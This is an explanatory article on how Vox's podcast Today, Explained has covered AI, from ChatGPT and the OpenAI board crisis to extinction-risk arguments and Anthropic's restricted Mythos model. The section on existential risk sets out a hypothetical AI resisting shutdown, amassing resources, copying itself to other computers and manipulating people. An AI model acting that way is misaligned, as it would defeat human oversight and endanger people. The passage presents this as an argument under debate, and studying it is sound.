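# AI on Vox's Today, Explained podcast: ChatGPT, existential risk and regulation

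## The show, its format and how often it covers AI

Vox's *Today, Explained* is a daily news podcast hosted by Sean Rameswaram and Noel King. Each episode gives the background a listener needs to follow one story. The show's subjects range from wars and elections to pop albums and the price of eggs, and it has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

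Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias founded Vox, an American news and opinion website, in 2014 as part of the company Vox Media. They wanted to supply the context that ordinary news stories leave out, an approach called explanatory journalism. The site leans liberal, and critics have complained since its first year that it presents opinions as explanation. This lean matters more for an episode on AI law than for one on how a chatbot works.

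Vox's *Today, Explained* began as a podcast in 2018 and also has a radio version. Apple Podcasts listed about 1,800 episodes in 2025. King came to the show from NPR, the American public radio network, where she co-hosted *Morning Edition* until 2021. She is also the show's editorial director. Guest hosts sometimes fill in. One of them, David Pierce of The Verge, a technology site that Vox Media also published, hosted an AI episode in May 2024.

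Since March 2025, the feed has also carried a Sunday episode by Jonquilyn Hill, who hosts *Explain It to Me*, a Vox podcast based on questions listeners phone in. The Sunday episodes cover topics such as dating, house prices and car headlights. In their first months, most ran about 32 minutes, a little longer than the weekday show. That April, one reviewer on Apple Podcasts begged Vox to leave the format alone.

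### How an episode works

A weekday episode usually opens with clips from news coverage. The first guest, often a reporter from Vox or The Verge, then tells the host the story. After a break, a second guest adds history, an argument or a look ahead. The episode of 10 December 2024, on the killing of the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, followed this format. A reporter from the local news site Gothamist explained whom the police had arrested, and a reporter from the health news site STAT explained why so many people were angry with the company.

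The December 2023 episode "EU vs. AI" follows the same format. Jess Weatherbed of The Verge discussed the European Union's new AI law, and Anu Bradford of Columbia University discussed the "Brussels effect", her term for companies applying EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several.

Other AI episodes fit this format less well. Vox released seven episodes mainly about AI between October 2023 and May 2025, but it names two guests in its descriptions of only three. In one of those, "ClassGPT", the guests were a professor who had banned AI tools from class and another who had embraced them, so the episode presented two sides of a dispute rather than a story and its background. Vox names one guest for three other episodes and none for the remaining one, though its descriptions are only two or three sentences long and may not list everyone who speaks.

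Of the seven guests Vox names, six are journalists, counting the photography specialist Fred Ritchin, and the seventh is Bradford. None of them builds AI systems. Reporters are well placed to explain what a company promised, what it released and who fell out with whom, but technical disputes about what a model can do, or will soon be able to do, are harder to settle with these guests.

A typical episode of Vox's *Today, Explained* lasted about 26 minutes in late 2023 and nearly 28 by the spring of 2025, but by November 2026 most weekday episodes had shrunk to about 23. Running times stay within a few seconds of one another for weeks, as one would expect of a programme that also has to fill a radio slot. Two guests in a 26-minute episode get at most 13 minutes each, less the advertisements.

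Each of the seven AI episodes credits at least one fact-checker alongside its producers, editor and engineers. Vox publishes transcripts of the show.

### Some terms

A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on these models. Generative AI is the wider class of systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Existential risk from AI, informally called "AI doom", is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

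The last of these is the least intuitive. Its best-known illustration is a thought experiment that the journalist Julia Longoria retells in *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), an episode of The TED AI Show rebroadcast from her Vox series *Good Robot*. People give an AI far more intelligent than themselves the goal of making paperclips. It resists every attempt to switch it off, because it couldn't make paperclips while off, and eventually turns the whole galaxy into them. The AI understands that humans care about love and children, and it bears them no malice, but its only goal is paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who helped come up with the story, meant it as a warning against building such systems before anyone knows how to control them. Longoria also includes the opposing view, that talk of existential risk distracts from harm AI is already doing.

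### The AI episodes

Between 20 October 2023 and 11 May 2025, the feed carried 400 entries, including reruns and a few episodes from other podcasts. Seven of the 400, less than 2 per cent, were mainly about AI, or about one every twelve weeks.

The count depends on how broadly one defines an episode about AI. "Tater bot", from February 2025, covered lawsuits over algorithms that may help companies fix prices, including those of frozen potatoes. "The Zizian 'death cult'", from March 2025, was about a group of Silicon Valley computer scientists accused of killings. Including both brings the total to nine episodes, still little more than 2 per cent. Over the same months, Vox made at least seven episodes about Elon Musk and his ventures in business and government, and at least six about TikTok.

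Vox covered AI more than this count suggests. Its science podcast, *Unexplainable*, released *Good Robot*, a four-part series about AI and the people who fear it, and none of those episodes are among the 400 entries.

The table below lists the seven episodes and five more from the year to November 2026. Two of the five came out within days of each other in December 2025. Vox's *Let AI replace you* (2025) was one of Hill's Sunday episodes, and Vox's *AI: 1 — Humanity: 0* (2025) covered President Trump's order against state AI laws. Vox's *AI just got scarier* (2026) followed in April. The other two were among the 25 most recent episodes that Vox listed on 22 November 2026. A dash means that Vox's description does not name the host or guest.

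| Date | Episode | Host | Guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Nov 2023 | Chaos at OpenAI | King | Sigal Samuel (Vox) | OpenAI's board fires and rehires its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| 18 Dec 2023 | EU vs. AI | Rameswaram | Jess Weatherbed (The Verge), Anu Bradford (Columbia University) | The EU's AI law |
| 22 May 2024 | The AI hype machine | Pierce | Will Knight (Wired), Julia Angwin (investigative journalist) | New AI products measured against the companies' promises |
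| 12 Aug 2024 | ClassGPT | Rameswaram | Two professors, unnamed | Generative AI at universities |
| 13 Sep 2024 | We can't trust photos anymore | King | Fred Ritchin | Photo editing on Apple's first AI iPhone |
| 25 Sep 2024 | AI's nuclear option | Rameswaram | Evan Halper (The Washington Post) | Electricity for data centres |
| 30 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek deepdive | King | – | A cheap Chinese model that unsettled the markets |
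| 14 Dec 2025 | Let AI replace you | Hill | – | Free time if AI takes over busywork |
| 17 Dec 2025 | AI: 1 — Humanity: 0 | King | – | Trump's order against state AI laws |
| 16 Apr 2026 | AI just got scarier | Rameswaram | – | Whether to trust Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Late Oct 2026 | Life in the rage economy | – | – | Worsening customer service, and AI agents that act for the customer |
| Nov 2026 | AI also lost the election | – | – | Newly elected Democrats and the technology companies |

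The show times its AI episodes to news events. "Chaos at OpenAI" appeared the morning after the board took Altman back, and the photography episode came out the week Apple announced its phone. "AI's nuclear option" followed Microsoft's decision to help reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the site of the worst nuclear accident in the United States. "ClassGPT" came out at the start of the academic year. A daily show works this way with every subject, but with AI it can miss progress, because many improvements in the models come without a scandal or product launch to prompt an episode. The show went five months without an AI episode after "EU vs. AI" and four months after "AI's nuclear option".

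Two of the 25 episodes in the autumn of 2026 were about AI. That is 8 per cent, more than four times the earlier share, but one episode more or less would change the figure by four percentage points, and these weeks fell around a midterm election in which AI was an issue. The change in subject is clearer. Four of the seven earlier AI episodes dealt with products or their side effects, in classrooms, photographs and power stations. Three of the five later ones dealt with who controls the AI companies and whether governments can control them.

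### Vox's own interests

In 2024 Vox Media announced a partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies Vox covers. Under such agreements, a publisher generally lets an AI company use its articles to answer users' questions or to train models. Longoria, who had recently started working with Vox, brought up the partnership unprompted on The TED AI Show as part of her reason for making *Good Robot*. She did not explain its terms, and said, "I'm not totally sure what it means."

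Vox does not mention the partnership in its written description of any *Today, Explained* episode about AI from August 2024 to January 2025, although a host can mention it on air, as Longoria did. Vox does name grants in its descriptions. When a journalism fellowship helped to pay for a series on the drug MDMA in August 2024, Vox named the fellowship in each description. In the description of "Let AI replace you", Vox likewise credits a grant from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, with a note that Vox had full discretion over the result. A listener who relied on the descriptions alone would learn who supported a particular episode, but not that Vox has a standing agreement with the best-known company in AI.

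There is no sign that the agreement has led the show to treat OpenAI gently. Vox introduced the episode "AI just got scarier" by writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "proving the inherent difficulties in trusting AI companies with our future". One harsh episode is evidence against overt favoritism, but it cannot rule out subtler effects, such as an influence on which stories the show covers.

In May 2026, after the agreement, James Murdoch, a son of the media owner Rupert Murdoch, bought half of Vox Media's assets, including the Vox website, for around $300 million and put them under his company Lupa Systems. Six months later, Vox still described the podcast as part of the Vox Media Podcast Network.

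Vox has a different sort of interest in AI through Future Perfect, a section it started in 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. The section reports from the standpoint of philanthropy and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Existential risk from AI is one of the movement's leading concerns. In November 2022 the magazine *Reason* reported that Vox had also received a grant from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to effective altruist causes. Future Perfect and *Today, Explained* have separate teams but sometimes work together, as they did on a March 2025 episode about falling birth rates.

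Future Perfect also collaborated on *Good Robot*, where its closeness to the subject is visible. Kelsey Piper, one of its writers, told Longoria on The TED AI Show that she found Yudkowsky's work at 15 through his Harry Potter fan fiction and then read his blog, where several of her housemates had once posted. Piper was thinking about AI long before most journalists and knows the case for existential risk as an insider. She also came to it as a teenager who found it "cool and exciting and interesting", and Longoria, who calls herself a "normie" on the subject, asked her to explain it again without the thought experiments.

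## Episodes on ChatGPT and what chatbots can do

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 13 December, Rameswaram hosted "Art-ificial intelligence", in which James Vincent, a reporter for The Verge, explained the new chatbots and the new programs that generate images from written descriptions. OpenAI had opened its own image generator, DALL-E 2, to everyone only that September.

### Autocomplete

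Vincent described chatbots as "vast autocomplete systems". They learn to predict the next word in a sentence and have no stored set of facts to draw on. A sentence can sound plausible and still be wrong, so they tend to present false information as true. The Verge has since reused this passage next to an answer that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, gave when asked how AI works. The quoted answer also used the comparison with autocomplete and mentioned "educated guesses", but it did not include Vincent's warning about falsehoods.

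A large language model works on short pieces of text called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in a huge collection of books and web pages.

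This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Suppose a user asks where a little-known chemist was born. The chemist's name may have appeared only once or twice in the training data, but the data included many biographies, in which the name of a city usually follows the word "born". The model will therefore name a city, and the sentence will look correct even if the city is wrong.

The autocomplete comparison explains ChatGPT's errors better than its success. GPT-3 had been predicting words since 2020 but had attracted far less attention. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further, using sample answers written by people and their rankings of the model's own answers. This taught it to answer a question, where a plain autocomplete system might have continued with more questions.

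Most image generators of 2022 used a different method, called diffusion. Engineers added random noise to captioned pictures and trained a model to remove it a little at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. This method also produces what looks likely, and early pictures often contained six-fingered hands or signs in gibberish, which let viewers tell that the pictures were generated. By September 2024 the show was running an episode called "We can't trust photos anymore".

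### "The AI hype machine"

In "The AI hype machine", from May 2024, Pierce and his guests, Will Knight and Julia Angwin, compared a new batch of products with the companies' promises. According to Vox's summary, the guests judged the products better than what came before but "not even close" to the world-changing technology that the companies' chief executives had described.

OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May. A day later Google announced that it would put AI Overviews, answers written by a model, above its ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. Within days of the episode, people were sharing an AI Overview that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick, advice that came from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Google had given its model web pages to work from, which should help with the lack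 of facts that Vincent described, but the model presented the joke as real advice.

Angwin, who founded the news site Proof News, also objected to how companies reported their models' abilities. She gave an example at around the same time in *How Tired Tropes Drive AI Coverage*, from *On the Media* on the New York public radio station WNYC. Responding to a news clip about OpenAI's GPT-4 passing the American bar exam with a score in the top 10 per cent, she said "that claim was debunked recently."

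Eric Martínez of MIT had published the main re-examination that spring, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He disputed OpenAI's choice of comparison group, but not that GPT-4 would pass. The top 10 per cent figure was based on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would rank at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and at about the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, he put it slightly below the middle. This was still a remarkable result for a computer program in 2023, though much less striking than the headline figure.

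Journalists had repeated the headline, and WNYC's *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine* put part of the blame on them. Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter, argued that the press was recycling lazy stories about the future of work that had once boosted Uber and Airbnb. Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, described how AI leaders such as Sam Altman use the press to lobby regulators and investors. Vox's summary mentions only the chief executives. Harnett's criticism is awkward for a show that relies heavily on reporters as guests, although inviting Angwin was a reasonable response to it.

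The guests' verdict is hard to test because the promises rarely came with a date. It was a fair description of what people could buy in May 2024, but little help in predicting how long the gap between the promises and the products would last.

### "DeepSeek deepdive"

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many expensive chips. King hosted the episode "DeepSeek deepdive" on 30 January.

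Science Friday's *How DeepSeek's AI Compares To Established Models* (2025) covered the same subject eight days later, with Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* as the guest. R1 matched or beat the leading systems at a lower cost, and it apparently needed less human input in training. DeepSeek did this largely by giving the model math and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarding it for correct answers. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

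R1's savings were less certain than its ability. The widely reported figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and left out the earlier research. R1 needed less energy in parts of its processing, but experts told Science Friday that it was too early to say whether it would use less overall. A model that writes pages of reasoning for each answer can use up much of the energy it saved in training.

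OpenAI also said in the week of King's episode that it had seen signs of distillation, the training of one model on the output of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. One US official told Reuters in November that the US government considers this the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with those developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, R1's price was low partly because American companies had already paid for some of the work.

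### The same limits in late 2026

Developers still begin as Vincent described, by teaching a model to predict text and measuring progress by how well it does so. But they now add a great deal of the kind of training that DeepSeek used, and they let models search the web and run programs. Calling the finished model "autocomplete" is therefore misleading, though the term still fits the first stage of training.

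Mathematics is the best example of this because a plausible but false proof is worthless. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted on his blog. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was settled the same month with the help of AI. A listener who took "autocomplete" to mean that chatbots could only rearrange existing text would not have expected either result.

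Test scores have risen just as steeply. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, reported a best score of 8 per cent. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent in November 2026, using tools. The gap between promise and product that Knight and Angwin described has closed in some fields within two and a half years.

False answers have become rarer but still occur. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They used only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the test is harder than everyday use. The five best models got between 96 and 98 per cent right on a single try. When the researchers repeated each question, reworded it slightly and counted only consistent success, the average fell to 86 per cent, so a user who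 asked again or rephrased the question could get a wrong answer about one time in seven. Nearly three-quarters of the errors came from misreading images. The typical answer is now right, but Vincent's warning is still good advice for anyone who has to rely on a particular answer.

Angwin's complaint about the bar exam also still applies. GPT-6.2 Astra recently became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which the leading models had scored under 1 per cent in March 2026. It did so in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Both scores would have astonished the guests of 2024, but reporting only the first in a headline would repeat the mistake that Martínez found.

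### Chatbots in the classroom

As the systems improved, the show spent more time on what people did with them. The clearest example is "ClassGPT", an August 2024 episode with one teacher who was for generative AI and one who was against it. The title of a 2025 episode, "Chat BFF", uses the slang for a best friend.

The teacher with the ban was Olivia Stowell. Vox's description calls both guests professors, but Stowell was a doctoral student at the University of Michigan who taught her own courses. According to Villanova English's *VU English Alum on Today Explained (plus five reasons to shun AI)* (2024), a post by the department where she took her master's degree, she had expected ChatGPT to be "a flash in the pan". Then, in the autumn of 2023, she was a teaching assistant on a television course in which students had to write about reactions on social media. She noticed the same phrases and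 sentence structures again and again in one student's work, and the student admitted to using ChatGPT. The university had no general policy that she knew of, so teachers were making their own. She read academic papers and news reports before settling on a ban, and she gives her students five reasons for it:

1. The class exists to improve their writing, and they won't improve if they don't write.
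2. Using AI raises problems of academic honesty.
3. AI does not produce reliably accurate results.
4. ChatGPT does serious harm to the environment.
5. OpenAI and other AI companies have exploited workers.

Only the third reason gets weaker as the models improve, and it has weakened most since 2024. The first arguably grows stronger, since students have less and less need to write anything. The show covered the electricity use behind the fourth reason six weeks later, in "AI's nuclear option". Better answers don't address the fifth reason. The best-known evidence for it is a January 2023 report in *Time* that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text.

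Universities have nevertheless moved towards the other guest's position. Columbia Magazine's *Chatbots Have Entered the Classroom. What Happens Next?* describes academics who now talk openly, even enthusiastically, about AI in teaching, four years after the first wave of suspicious essays. In one programming course, students first wrote code by hand. Their teachers then graded them on how well they used AI to improve it and whether they could find and correct the AI's mistakes. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia's engineering school, said that he and his colleagues used to train violinists and cellists, and that their students are now more like conductors, who evaluate and coordinate the code that AI writes.

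This arrangement answers part of Stowell's first objection, because students still have to produce something of their own before they use the chatbot. It also turns her third objection into an exercise. But it suits programming better than a course about television, where writing is much of what students are there to learn.

Whether students learn more with AI depends a good deal on how they use it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) examined AI tutors in the courses of 30 instructors at an American university. Sections with access to the tutor finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course. But in Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind found that eight weeks with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. Teachers led those sessions, and the stronger students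 gained most.

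## Episodes on the OpenAI board crisis and the dangers of AI

King hosted "Chaos at OpenAI" on 22 November 2023. The night before, OpenAI had agreed to take back Sam Altman, the chief executive its board had fired the previous Friday. Vox names one guest, its reporter Sigal Samuel, who came on to explain what had happened and what it meant for the future of AI.

### Five days in November 2023

Four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman on Friday 17 November, apparently over a video call. They accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example, as Tsai recorded that day in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. They expected him to stay in his job, but he resigned. Three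 senior researchers followed him, according to Max Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*.

The board had not warned OpenAI's investors, who spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati also wanted to rehire both men. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

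Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit. On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. More than 500 people signed that day, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees eventually did. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to fire Altman and had defended the vote as the board "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

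OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Sam Altman to return as CEO late on Tuesday, as Mollman reported in *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO* (2023). Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

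### Why a nonprofit board could fire the chief executive

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Both men had expressed grave concerns about the dangers of AI, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. The research turned out to need far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, controlled by the nonprofit's board.

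OpenAI capped investors' profits. The first backers could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. OPB's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) points out that Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

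The board's size also mattered. It had nine members at the start of 2023, when four votes would not have been a majority. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, left in March, two others followed, and nobody had replaced them by November. Of the remaining six, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that McCauley and Toner had worked in the effective altruism movement. Many people in that movement fear that AI could end humanity.

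Samuel wrote in Vox that week that the underlying conflict was between OpenAI's aims of building AI smarter than people and making sure that it was good for them. She compared this tension to a geological fault that was always likely to give way. A month earlier, Toner had published a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the caution of its rival Anthropic, and Altman had complained to her about it. Many people guessed that the directors had seen something frightening in OpenAI's research, but Shear wrote on his first day that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

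Altman had often cited the board as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. When Guest and Meaker (2023) put that remark to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, for *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, he replied, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded more harshly that OpenAI was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism".

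Money was certainly a factor, since employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Microsoft supplied the computers. But the directors had asked 770 people to accept the loss of a popular leader without telling them why, and a fuller explanation might have kept some of them on the board's side. By Tuesday there was a reasonable case for taking Altman back even if he had deserved to go. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the board would have controlled an empty company, and the same people would have continued their work for a firm that answers to its shareholders. The headline of Samuel's article suggested that the board may have been right both to fire him and to rehire him.

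### What came out later

King and Samuel had to explain the firing without knowing why it had happened. Within weeks, *The Washington Post* reported that a few senior employees had gone to the board that autumn and described Altman as psychologically abusive. Murati, who had seemed to be on Altman's side, was one of the sources of the case against him. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she told directors she had doubts about his leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever began to document what he did. After the firing, she and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

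Toner gave her own account on The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. After her paper appeared, she said, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey describes a similar incident, in which Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she found that only one had been approved.

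Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the affair in *OpenAI #12* and concluded that Altman had deserved to be fired, above all for misleading directors about what their colleagues had said.

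The main evidence in Altman's favor is a review that OpenAI's new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the firing to a loss of trust and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

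This can be reconciled with Toner's account. The directors claimed that they could not supervise a man whose reports they did not believe, not that a particular model was about to hurt anyone. A board that gets false reports about safety checks can't do much about safety. Samuel's explanation, based on how OpenAI was set up, has therefore held up better than the rumours of a secret breakthrough.

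OpenAI's structure has since changed. Fortune (2024) reported that by September 2024 OpenAI was planning to free itself from the nonprofit's control while raising money at a valuation of $150 billion. It gave up part of that plan after objections. Under the arrangement it completed in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of a for-profit company and still appoints its directors. Rameswaram later hosted an episode about this, "OpenAI owes us $180 billion", and Vox does disclose its own agreement with OpenAI in that episode's description. The board can still formally fire Altman, but any director considering it would know that the last attempt failed.

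### The argument that AI could kill everyone

In May 2023, six months before his firing, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not explain how AI might kill everyone. Vox has covered that question at length outside its daily podcast, including in Kelsey Piper's November 2022 article "AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating".

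The argument starts from the fact that engineers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and can't yet reliably tell from a model's billions of numbers what it has learned to pursue. A goal that is slightly wrong may then do great damage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point mathematically. If the state of the world depends on many variables and a system's goal includes only some of them, a system that pursues the goal as hard as it can will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a self-driving car whose goal includes the length of the journey, but not the passengers' comfort or the safety of pedestrians, has no reason to brake for a pedestrian.

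A driver can take over from a self-driving car that drives badly, but the argument goes that people might be unable to take control back from a very capable AI. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, so the AI would have reason to gather both and, as in the paperclip story, to resist being shut down. If it also planned, persuaded and programmed better than people do, it might succeed. It could copy itself to other computers, pay people to work for it or trick them into it, and use them to make something like an engineered virus.

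Each step is possible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. A sceptic can accept that goals go wrong and still expect developers to notice in weaker systems, where mistakes do less harm. A sceptic can also doubt that intelligence alone gives anyone that much power over factories, armies and the rest of the physical world. Researchers disagreed widely in a 2022 survey that Piper cited. Of those who replied, 48 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, while a quarter put the chance at zero. About one in six of the people invited took part, and those already worried may have been more likely to answer.

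Tyler Austin Harper, a sceptic who teaches environmental studies at Bates College in Maine, was the guest on *A brief history of extinction panics* (2024), an episode of about 50 minutes on another Vox podcast, The Gray Area. He discussed the most outlandish predictions about AI and the problems he finds more plausible, and compared the mood in Silicon Valley with earlier panics. In a *New York Times* essay a month before, he had discussed the 1920s, when Winston Churchill wondered in print whether humanity would destroy itself and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", showed machines wiping out almost everyone. Harper thinks such panics express the anxieties of powerful people in times of social change and distract from problems that can be solved.

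History of this kind is good evidence about why people find the idea of extinction gripping, but weaker evidence about whether they are right. It does not address any step of the argument, and no historian would be alive to write about an extinction panic that turned out to be justified. The people who were frightened in the 1920s were wrong about the date, but two decades later physicists did build a weapon that could destroy cities.

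The subject has since spread well beyond specialist podcasts. In September 2026, NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on a surge of such fears within a single week.

### "AI just got scarier"

In April 2026 a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors said he hated AI, and he was carrying a note that warned of humanity's impending extinction. Days later two people drove past the house and one of them fired a gun at it. Police arrested all three. Rameswaram opened the 16 April episode with these attacks and Altman's response to the first. Altman had partly blamed a recent *New Yorker* profile, which he called "incendiary", although he had taken part in it.

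Andrew Marantz, one of the profile's two writers, was the first guest. He and Ronan Farrow had interviewed more than 100 people for the article, which is 18,000 words long by Mowshowitz's count in *OpenAI #16*. Most of the interviewees doubted whether Altman could be trusted. Some were competitors, but others still worked with him. Marantz said that Altman's critics think he "tells people what they want to hear".

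Marantz gave examples from three groups. Researchers took large pay cuts to join OpenAI because Altman had told them it would be the careful laboratory, and then watched it speed up the race. Some investors felt equally misled, as if they had paid to save the Amazon rainforest and the charity had become a lumber company. Government officials heard Altman ask the Biden administration for more regulation and later thank President Trump for being "pro-business, pro-innovation". Marantz mentioned that Altman also had defenders in the article but did not go into their arguments. No one from OpenAI was a guest, and Altman was heard only in old recordings.

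The criticism is serious because many people described the same pattern, including some who had nothing to gain from it, and because it matches what Toner and Sutskever said about 2023. A change of position alone would not prove dishonesty, since a company that wanted regulation in 2023 might honestly prefer less of it after seeing the proposals.

Marantz saw Altman's character as the smaller problem. Many of the people he interviewed objected to so much depending on any one person's honesty. Altman used to agree, and had said for years that nobody, himself included, should be trusted with this much power. He had also suggested restrictions that never came into force. Marantz and Farrow asked him whether leading such a company brought a special moral responsibility, and expected him to readily say yes.

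Rameswaram also let Marantz answer the charge that the talk of danger is marketing. Marantz replied that this gets harder to believe as AI spreads into warfare, energy and the information people read. These examples show that AI is important, but not that it threatens to kill everyone. More modestly, he also thought it "at least worth taking seriously" that the people building AI say it terrifies them.

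The second half was about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, had just decided not to release to the public. Hayden Field, who covers AI for The Verge, explained that Anthropic had built Mythos for general use and then discovered that it was unexpectedly good at finding security flaws. Within hours it found serious bugs in decades-old software. A criminal could ask it for the same list of weaknesses that a bank would use to make repairs. Anthropic therefore gave access to Google, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and a few dozen other organisations that run or maintain important systems, on condition that they report what they learned.

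Anthropic justified this by saying that other developers would have similar models within 3 to 12 months, so defenders needed a head start. OpenAI was already restricting access to a comparable model of its own. Rameswaram asked whether anyone was discussing withholding such tools permanently. Field welcomed the question but had heard little discussion of the idea, because the experts she spoke to believed that attackers already used AI and that only AI could keep up with them.

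This half was less critical of its subject than the first. Field had no access to Mythos, so she relied largely on Anthropic's account of what it could do. A company also benefits from announcing that its product is too powerful to sell. OpenAI made a similar announcement in 2019 about GPT-2, an early language model, and released it in full nine months later without any obvious disaster. Mythos differs in that other people can check and repair the security flaws it finds. Field did suggest that Anthropic had a self-interested reason to offer Mythos to the government. The company had recently fallen out with the Department of Defense over two limits it wanted on military use, and the offer might win back some favour.

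By November 2026 Anthropic had adopted a compromise between the two options Rameswaram raised. It sold the public a version of its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, though Anthropic still decides who gets access.

### The Zizians

Given the note that Altman's attacker was carrying, anyone who covers these fears faces the awkward question of how far to connect an argument with the people who turn violent over it. King had dealt with a related case in "The Zizian 'death cult'" on 6 March 2025, with guest Max Read, whose newsletter had explained the OpenAI crisis to outsiders in 2023.

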